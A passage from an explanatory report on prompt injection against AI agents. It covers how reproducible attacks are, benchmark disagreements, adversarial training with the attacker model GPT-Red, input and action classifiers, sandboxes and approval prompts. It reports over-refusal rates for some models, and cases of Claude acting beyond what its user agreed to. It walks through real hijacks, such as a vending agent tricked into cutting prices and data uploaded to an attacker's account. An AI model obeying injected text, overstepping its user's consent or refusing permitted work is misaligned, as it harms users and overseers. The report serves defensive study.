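The Gray Swan competition provides some evidence about how much results vary when little else changes. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, including on the models each attack had originally beaten, and some failed the second time. At least 50% worked again on the Claude and GPT families, which were among the most robust. The rate was about the same for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

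These were close to ideal conditions, with the same attack text, conversation and target action. Randomness came from the attacked model and also from other language models, which simulated the tool results in some scenarios and judged the agent's answer in most. Still, someone trying to repeat an attack from a blog post would usually control much less.

The reruns also show that successes against strong models weren't just luck. If every attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance of success, almost none of the reruns would have worked. A few attacks on such a model seem to work quite often, while most hardly ever do.

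We can't tell from the overall rerun rate how reliable any particular attack is. If 50% of reruns succeed, it could be that every attack works half the time, or that half of them always work and the rest were flukes. Dziemian and colleagues were able to test each attack only once per model, and they recommend repeated runs.

### What one screen recording is worth

A genuine screen recording shows that an attack worked at least once, on one version of a product and with one set-up. This refutes a claim that the attack is impossible. The recording doesn't give a success rate, because viewers can't see how many attempts failed before it. If an attack works 10% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to film.

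A failed attempt to repeat the attack is weak evidence too. If the same attack succeeds 10% of the time, a second tester who tried it ten times would have about a 35% chance of failing every time. The tester would need 29 failures in a row to reject a 10% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

OpenAI's safety bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting problems, accepts agent hijacks only if they can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some attacks that matter. If an attacker sent an email with a 10% success rate to 1,000 people whose assistants would read it, about 100 of the attacks would succeed. Ten tries are also too few to establish whether an attack meets the threshold, since five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

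A vendor that blocks the exact text of a reported attack may leave the underlying weakness in place, even if the attack reliably fails when retested. Chen and colleagues replayed injections found on live websites against seven agents, and the original texts succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each text, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the agent. Part of the increase comes from having more tries.

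### The same page in four forms

Two testers can also give an agent the same page in different forms, such as HTML code, simplified text called Markdown, a structured outline called an accessibility tree, or a screenshot. Converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. If an attack works on an agent that reads HTML but fails on one that reads screenshots, the second agent may never have received the injection.

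BrowseSafe++, which researchers at Perplexity and two universities published in October 2026, is designed to avoid this problem. It contains 38,675 pairs, each made up of a page with an injection and the same page without it. Most of the injections come from live websites that a browser agent had visited over the previous year. Chen and colleagues kept each injection unchanged but replaced names and private details in the text around it. They then made all four forms of each page and used a model to check that the injection survived in every form and that the clean page looked harmless in every form. If a pair failed, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page, and they dropped the pair after three failures.

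This step removed about 30% of the remaining pages from live websites. Some may have failed because the clean page looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't measure how often conversion destroys an injection. It does suggest that a tester who skips the check could easily end up comparing different attacks.

The page's format affected the results even when it preserved the whole injection. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, detected 73.7% of the attacks in its best text format, but 87.7% in at least one of the three text formats. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and worse on the other two text formats. GPT-5.4 nano scored 38 out of 100 on screenshots and 78 on its best text format. The score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

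In these tests, the models only had to say whether a page contained an injection, not carry out a task using the page. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection when asked to look for one. One tester could therefore correctly report that a model recognises an attack, while another correctly reports that the model follows it.

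### Do different benchmarks rank models alike?

Li and colleagues found almost no agreement in how four safety benchmarks ranked the same models (the Kendall's W of 0.10 mentioned earlier). Two of the four, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, measure prompt injection, yet the reported attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 100% on AgentDojo and zero on InjecAgent. Grok 4.20 had the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 40%, but the worst results on harmful requests and on breaking rules to reach a goal.

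The AgentDojo results may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success rates as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score already counts successful attacks, the subtraction makes the safest models look the worst. Opus 4.6's 100% rate is also hard to reconcile with its much lower rates on the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute the results to very capable agents following every instruction, including injected ones, and cite the similar rankings across most parts of AgentDojo as support. But the rankings would be just as similar if the scores were reversed.

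The direction of the AgentDojo score could change the conclusion. For the 11 models with complete results, the published, rounded scores give a W of about 0.19 if tied models share a rank. If the AgentDojo scores are reversed, W rises to about 0.56, which is moderate agreement. InjecAgent contributes little either way, because all but one of those models scored zero on it. The study is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks disagree, at least until somebody checks the direction of the AgentDojo score. Outsiders can check it because the study's scripts and result summaries are public.

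Two published scores on the AgentDojo benchmark may also come from different sets of tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, has a version that fixes bugs, drops low-quality tasks and adds attacks aimed at stealing data in bulk. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a guide to running the benchmark in a common testing framework, explains that the default run omits one group of tasks because a larger group contains it. Li and colleagues used both groups, and only five of their models completed the larger one.

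### What a reproducible report records

Li and colleagues compared 45 benchmarks and related resources, and 26 lacked at least one basic detail, such as the number of tasks or tools. They want future benchmarks to describe the attacker and the agent's authority, report how much results vary between runs, and explain how they checked any model used as a judge. When a report describes a single attack, the following information would let someone else make a fair attempt to reproduce it.

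| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and any model that can take over from it | Two models under one product name can differ in resistance |
| Harness version and date of each test | Vendors change products, sometimes within days of a report |
| Settings, including temperature, extended thinking and filters | Each can change the result |
| Tools, logged-in accounts, permissions and confirmation requests | They determine what a hijacked agent can do |
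| A saved copy of the page or message, in the form the agent received | The original may change, and conversion may remove the injection |
| Every try and every success | A success means little without the number of failures |
| The success criterion, set before the test, and who judged it | A looser criterion gives a higher rate |
| Isolated test accounts with dummy data | Nobody gets hurt, and others can recreate the set-up |

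The success criterion includes easily overlooked decisions, such as how to count refusals. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess many HTML pages. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean pages it assessed, but the rate was 23.6% if refusals counted as flags. Either method is acceptable, but readers can't compare the result with others unless they know which one the researchers used.

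OpenAI's programme also requires test accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that researchers must own any account they target and must not put real accounts at risk.

A researcher can give the vendor the complete record of an attack privately and publish only the entry point, access, outcome and success rate. Outsiders can then judge how serious the attack was, but they can't repeat it exactly.

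### Who should get the attack texts?

Researchers need the attack texts to check a result, but criminals could use the same texts. Gray Swan compromised by giving different groups different amounts of data. Dziemian and colleagues published the competition's test kit, which lets anyone run the scenarios with their own attacks, but withheld most of the attack texts. They did publish 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Participating companies received the attacks on their own models and on open models. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full collection. Other researchers can ask for a test on the full collection without receiving it.

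One argument for releasing more attacks is that outsiders could check the results independently. The 95 public attacks are the ones that failed on every closed model, so outsiders can't use them to check the results for Claude or GPT. They have to trust Gray Swan, which sells security testing, or the two government institutes. Academics and small companies also get fewer examples for building defences than the large developers do. Withholding the attacks may not delay attackers for long either, since the competition's participants found thousands of successful attacks in three weeks.

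The argument for withholding the attack texts is that publishing them would save attackers work. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too. A vendor can't remove such a general weakness as quickly as it can patch an ordinary software bug. The benchmark would also lose its usefulness sooner if the texts were published, as with other fixed sets of attacks.

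People reuse published attack texts. The IPI-proxy library, which Chen, Toyoda and colleagues built for authorised testing, contains 820 attack texts from six published benchmarks. A criminal could collect the same material.

In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues favoured more openness. They acknowledge that making their injections available risks misuse, but they also value giving defenders real examples. They removed injections that contained other people's private information. Their choice is easier to defend than publishing Gray Swan's strongest attacks would be, because most of their injections were already on live websites and rarely worked unchanged. Some risk remains, since their automated attacker used the same texts as starting points and often succeeded.

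Gray Swan's compromise seems right for attacks that still work on widely used products. The case for secrecy weakens once the affected models are out of use and the attacks no longer work on their successors. Publishing the attack texts then would let outsiders check the original results at much less risk. Open models are harder to handle this way because people can keep running old copies for years, and no vendor can update those copies.

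## How far have training and filters helped?

Developers make agents harder to hijack mainly by training the model to ignore strangers' instructions and by adding filters that check what the model reads and what it tries to do. Attack success rates have fallen substantially since 2025 and are lowest in products that use both methods. But most published figures come from companies testing their own models, so it is harder to tell how well the improvement would hold up against a new attacker.

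### Training against an attacker

In each round of adversarial training, a person or another model writes an injection and puts it in something the agent will read during a practice task. The agent does the task, and a program or a second model checks whether the agent obeyed the injection. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. In the version Anthropic described in November 2025, it put injections into simulated web pages and rewarded Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply.

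A model can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks and still fail on new ones, so developers search for attacks that work on the current model, train it to resist them, and search again.

In December 2025 OpenAI described such a loop for its Atlas browser. It trained a language model to find attacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training reinforces those that work. This method suits attacks on browser agents because an attack may take many steps before the attacker learns whether it succeeded. The trained attacker, which produced the resignation letter attack, could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

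OpenAI then trained the agent on these attacks, prioritizing those it still failed to resist, and released the retrained model to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. The process didn't catch everything, and Zenity reported its attack on Atlas the following month.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacker model. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defender models learned at the same time. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't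 win by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. It had trained earlier models, from GPT-5.3 onward, against weaker versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because criminals could misuse it.

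To test whether GPT-Red could attack in unfamiliar settings, OpenAI rebuilt the arena from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts for either side, so the true difference in skill could be smaller. The gap is still striking because Anthropic had written eight months earlier that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". Automated attackers have improved since then, but people may still be better at thinking of situations that nobody has built a test for, which the arena couldn't measure.

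In another test, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an agent that set prices and managed orders for a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent through messages and achieved all three of its goals. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The losses were trivial, but the test shows that attacks practised on a copy of a product can work on the real one.

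OpenAI also had GPT-Red try to steal data from a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. It succeeded in more of them, and used fewer tokens, than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI only prompted it to attack. This suggests that GPT-Red's training mattered, and that a generally capable model isn't automatically a good attacker.

### Does the resistance carry over to other attackers?

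OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Direct injections come from the user, so this result is weak evidence of how well a browser agent would resist injections in the web pages it reads.

OpenAI added results for indirect injection to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the average attack success rate was 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate was about 75 times its rate for direct injections.

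The 0.05% is also an average. An early version of GPT-Red found one class of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says only that this class now works on Sol less than 10% of the time, so it may still succeed far more often than the average attack.

Any attack success rate per attempt depends on which attacks the attacker tries:

success rate = Σ P(a) × s(a)

Here P(a) is the share of attempts that use attack a, and s(a) is the chance that the attack works. Training against GPT-Red lowers s(a) for the attacks that GPT-Red usually writes. Another attacker will have a different P(a), and may often use attacks that GPT-Red rarely or never produced.

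The Gray Swan benchmark offers a partial check because its attacks come from human competitors. Anthropic published results for several companies' models in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against the full GPT-Red, did hardly any better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which was trained against a weaker version. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. But on OpenAI's own hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed only a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier.

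Of the three GPT-5.6 versions, Luna did best in OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests but worst on Gray Swan's benchmark. On that benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, compared with 30.4% against Terra.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose to publish this comparison. Gray Swan also selected attacks that worked on many models, which makes its benchmark harder than a random sample of attacks. Neither point explains why Sol improved so much on one company's tests and so little on the other's. Most likely, much of what Sol learned applies to direct injections or to attacks that resemble GPT-Red's. Resistance to a developer's own attacker is a good sign, but it can't replace independent testing.

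OpenAI's later models seem to do better. In results OpenAI published in October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the tests were the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate for indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 2.87%.

For the larger GPT-6 Astra, ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the same 99.99% for direct injections but a failure rate of 8.5% for indirect ones. It compares this with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, which is exactly what Anthropic reported that month for 15 attempts on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. The 8.5% is therefore probably also a rate after 15 attempts. If so, it doesn't mean that Astra is three times as easy to hijack as GPT-6 Sol. It would be an improvement for OpenAI, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on an older edition of the benchmark that seems to have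 been easier.

### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

The filters are classifiers, programs trained to sort things into categories. An input classifier checks a page, email or tool result for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. If it finds any, the product can block the content, warn the model or stop the task. Anthropic calls its input classifiers for tool results "probes". An action classifier checks the tool call the model wrote and decides whether the harness may run it.

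Anthropic combines the two in a setting called auto mode, so an attack has to get past the probes, persuade the model, and lead to an action that the second classifier allows. If these events were independent, the chance of success would be:

success = p × m × a

Here p is the chance that the probes miss the injection, m the chance that the model obeys it, and a the chance that the action classifier lets the harmful action through. If p were 20%, m 3.7% and a 11%, the attack would succeed about 0.08% of the time, although none of the three layers is close to perfect.

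The 11% comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. As Willison describes it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates understates the risk if the layers tend to fail together. An injection that looks like ordinary business to the model may look ordinary to a classifier too, as EchoLeak's email did. An attacker who knows about the filters can also search for an attack that passes all of them.

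Probes alone have had mixed results. In Anthropic's July coding tests with the automated attacker Shade, adding probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios broken from 13 to 4. Against Mythos 5, the success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11. That increase may be due to chance, but the probes clearly didn't help Mythos 5 much.

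Filters have also been weaker when the agent operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that in the February test of Opus 4.6, Shade reached 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts without safeguards and still reached 57.1% with them. For Opus 4.8, probes lowered the attacks' success rate per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from seven to eight out of 14.

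Developers use filters against malicious users too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which examine the model's internal activity, to detect misuse in cyberattacks. Confidence in such filters can be premature. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible, but the jailbreak that prompted US export controls came afterwards.

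### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published the longest series of results for browser agents, but it changed the test during that time. The rates below are per attempt, and the 2026 figures are for models using extended thinking.

| Published | Attacker | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
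| May 2026 | Professional red-teamers, 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | As in May | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | As in May | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | As in May | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| July 2026 | As in May | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

The first row can't be compared with the others because it used different attacks. Opus 4.8's 31.5% therefore doesn't mean that it was easier to hijack than Opus 4.5.

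The November test shows how much the filters had improved. Anthropic's original safeguards for its Chrome extension reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. Three other models had rates of 12.0% to 13.8% without safeguards, and the new filters cut those to between 1.9% and 2.4%. An older model with the new filters was much safer than the newest model with the old ones, though Anthropic still called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

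The May and July results are probably comparable, since both used 129 scenarios and gave the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8. If so, the model itself improved greatly between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The filters improved too. With safeguards, about six of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in May, and one did in July. The model hadn't changed, so the drop came from auto mode.

However, newer models weren't always more resistant. VentureBeat reports a rate of 5.9% without safeguards for Mythos Preview in the May test, far better than the later Mythos 5's rate in July. Sonnet 5 was also more resistant than Opus 5, the more capable model. Anthropic's training evidently doesn't produce the same resistance each time.

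The filters therefore protect users most when the model itself is poor at resisting attacks. The attackers broke 71 of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 without safeguards and none with auto mode. But VentureBeat notes that a company building its own agent on Anthropic's developer interface doesn't get these safeguards automatically. Unless it adds its own filters, the relevant result for Opus 5 is the one without safeguards, 11 broken scenarios out of 129.

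Opus 5's rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark is also for the model without safeguards, but it covers coding, computer use and other tools.

### Is browser injection nearly solved?

The Decoder suggested in its headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, was also confident about coding agents, saying "we’ve pretty much mitigated every attack".

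Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. He thought the labs' training was making attacks much harder, but wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

Less than three weeks later, on 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, in which content from a website led to the attacker's program running on the developer's computer. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for the main version of the attack, and three and four in five for two configurations of another version. With so few runs, three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere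 from about 23% to 88%, though even 23% is well above zero.

Both results can be correct because Trajectory Labs measured an average over 72 scenarios, while Rehberger looked for one attack that worked. Rehberger's attack also contained no malicious instruction for the model to follow, so a filter designed to detect injected instructions had little to detect. In a few runs, Claude noticed the attacker's program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

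That was a coding agent, and the evidence about browsers is less direct. Zenity and LayerX both hijacked Claude's browser extension, but Zenity reported its attacks months before Opus 5 existed and LayerX tested in June, so their demonstrations don't contradict the July figures. They do show that studying a whole product reveals weaknesses in how its parts fit together, which a set of test pages may not contain.

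In a case from July, Ayush Paul found that a web page could get Claude's chat product, which remembers facts about its users, to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic already limited which web addresses the product could open, but the attack used a gap in that rule. Anthropic then tightened the rule, a fix that didn't depend on Claude detecting the attack.

Other companies' products may be further behind. Also in July, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a new document and copy the hidden text into it, allowing the attack to spread from file to file. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but according to Willison, no measure yet stopped the whole class of attack.

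Failed attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. In June, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Yet Shade reached most of its goals against the same model in the February test. The emailers were mostly volunteers trying to extract one well-defined secret, and the assistant's instructions included a specific warning about such emails.

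Anthropic's browser test has a similar limit. It gave attackers ten tries per scenario, but its description doesn't make clear whether they could revise their attacks against auto mode. When Anthropic published the July system card, it was still setting up the bug bounty for outsiders to attack Opus 5 directly.

The results therefore support a narrower claim than "nearly solved": an injection written without knowledge of the filters now rarely works on Anthropic's best-protected products. This is a large improvement for ordinary users, who mostly face that kind of attack. It should be less reassuring to a company that a skilled attacker has a reason to target.

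### What each company publishes

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in spring 2026 and found that no two measured the same thing.

| Company | Where it measured prompt injection | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Attack success rates, with and without safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, using known attacks | A robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better |
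| Google, Gemini 3 | No published test | A statement that resistance had increased |
| Meta, Llama's protective software | The public AgentDojo benchmark | Attacks fell from 17.6% to 1.75% with two filters |

OpenAI's 0.963 and Anthropic's 31.5% don't show that OpenAI's model was far safer, because OpenAI used attacks it already knew, while Anthropic used professional attackers in a browser. OpenAI's score had fallen from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, which would mean that failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI didn't describe this as a step backwards, although Anthropic did say so when Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding.

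VentureBeat argues that the 31.5% should count in Anthropic's favour because buyers can use it. That seems right, because if buyers punish the company with the most alarming number, other companies will have a reason to run easier tests or publish nothing. But detailed figures don't make a product safe, and Anthropic has more to gain from publishing them because its models usually do well.

OpenAI has since disclosed more, starting in August with separate results for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has about two pages on prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has about seven, including separate results for each setting. OpenAI says Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions.

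Both companies released newer models in November, so the rates above no longer describe their latest ones. Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that Anthropic's card for those two models again has its own section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, so buyers can't assume that a newer model is as resistant as its predecessor.

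### Needless refusals

A model can become harder to attack just by doing less. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and gave it tasks designed to reveal needless refusals. The company reports that normal abilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no scores.

Anthropic publishes more detail about refusals of users' requests. In the July run of the coding test described earlier, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests, the highest rate, but helped with only 91.55% of permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious requests and helped with 99.82% of permitted ones. Anthropic had already noted that Sonnet 5 refused harmless cybersecurity requests more often than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also had the best browser result without safeguards. General caution might explain both its refusals and its browser result, though one model isn't enough to tell.

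Models can also refuse too little. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

These tests cover what users ask for. Prompt injection defences can also make an agent ignore a legitimate request in an email the user told it to deal with, or stop it on a harmless page. Such false alarms could easily outnumber real attacks. The survey of archived web pages found injections on about eight pages in a million. In a million typical pages, a filter that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would catch seven or eight injections and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

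If a product stopped work every time its filter flagged something, users would get annoyed and might turn the filter off. The developer can make the filter less sensitive, which means missing more attacks, or have the product respond to flags more mildly. Anthropic takes the second approach with its browser classifiers, which change how Claude behaves when they detect a likely attack. Much still depends on whether the model handles the suspicious page correctly.

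## Which permissions and sandboxes limit the damage?

Once an attack has fooled the model, the harm depends on what the agent can reach, as the attacks on Comet and Cline showed.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. As a rough formula:

expected harm = chance of a successful attack × damage the agent's access allows

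Training and filters make a successful attack less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, access it would have refused a year earlier. If better training cut the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 0.1%, but new access made the damage twenty times as great, the expected harm would double.

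### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Cline's issue-sorting agent broke this rule because it could run commands on a server, which sorting bug reports doesn't require. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

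The simplest limit is to separate read access from write access. An agent that can read a shared drive but not write to it can't delete or alter the files. It can still leak them if it has any way to send data out.

Credentials can also be narrow and short-lived. If Cline's publishing credentials had expired after each release, the one its maintainers overlooked would no longer have worked when someone used it. An agent can still misuse a short-lived credential during the task, so what the credential permits also matters. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that in the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's real GitHub credential. It has a limited one that works only with a separate program. That program checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing only the agreed branch of the project, and then adds the real credential.

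For browser agents, the equivalent is logged-out browsing, which OpenAI's security chief recommended for Atlas. A hijacked agent that isn't logged in can see only what any stranger could. It can compare hotel prices but can't book with the user's saved card or check the user's loyalty points.

### Why a sandbox needs two walls

In a sandbox, the operating system enforces limits on what the agent can do from outside the model. In Claude Code, the sandbox also covers any programs that the agent's commands start.

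Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. If it restricts only files, a hijacked agent can send out whatever it is allowed to read, such as a login key. If it restricts only the network, the agent can change files elsewhere on the computer to escape the sandbox and regain network access. A changed file can also make other programs run malware later, as the settings altered by the Mini Shai-Hulud worm did.

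By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write within the project folder and denies network access, according to InfoQ (2026). If the agent needs to reach a new website, Claude Code asks the user. Other products use stronger isolation. Willison reports that Anthropic runs its Cowork assistant in a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. He also quotes Anthropic's statement that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated".

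Sandboxes make agents somewhat less useful. A developer has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer requires an exception to the sandbox's restrictions. But a sandbox can also give an agent more freedom, because the user no longer has to approve every command inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%.

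### When the attacker uses an approved service

Neither wall stops an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed, in which a malicious file in the agent's workspace led the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox blocked most of the internet, but it had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service.

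The destination was on the approved list, so checking destinations couldn't catch the theft. Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking whose account a request uses. EchoLeak had exposed a similar gap in Microsoft's list of approved sites. Any service that holds data for many customers, such as a file store, code repository or form builder, can create this kind of gap.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still alter the code. Altered code is a risk even if the agent has no network access, because the developer may later run that code outside the sandbox.

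### Do people read approval requests?

A harness can also ask the user for approval before the agent acts. Claude Code originally asked before running most commands and making any file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

In the experiment with planted commands, only 13.6% of testers refused. This is better evidence that people aren't reading requests than a high approval rate, which doesn't prove it because most requests are probably harmless. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. That might explain the low overall refusal rate, but not the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout.

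About half of active users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because of poor programming rather than safety concerns. Still, users evidently read plans before rejecting them, so a few substantial questions may protect them better than hundreds of small ones.

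### Letting a classifier approve

In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks most of the agent's risky actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so an attacker's text can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't argue for a dangerous action.

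Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| Real cases in which Claude went further than its user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |

With only 52 real cases, the true rate in the last row could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a project hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete the project's history.

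In the planted-command experiment, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the human testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Both allowed another 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only slightly, from 11.0% with the classifier alone to 10.4%.

Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents can work longer without interruption, but it also advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. Rehberger's attack on auto mode supports that advice. A classifier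 can reasonably take over approvals from a tired person, but it is a poor replacement for a sandbox.

### Which permissions would users choose?

A different approach is to learn what each user would allow. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a user study. They found that people grant agents more access than a task needs, as they long have with other software. People became less willing to grant access after the agent made mistakes. Their choices depended strongly on the context in which the agent would share the data, but different groups of users chose similarly in the same context.

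Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these choices. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time. For users with no earlier decisions to learn from, the model was right 66.9% of the time, and one to four earlier decisions improved that accuracy by 10.8%.

These results suggest that software could handle many routine permissions. But the model predicts what people would choose, and people choose too much access, so even a perfectly accurate model would repeat that mistake. About one in 18 of its confident predictions was also wrong, an error rate that may be tolerable for sharing a food preference but not medical records.

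Researchers are far from settling which permissions and sandboxes limit the damage. A survey by Michael and Roesner compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and identifies gaps that still need work. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists it for a December 2026 workshop.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

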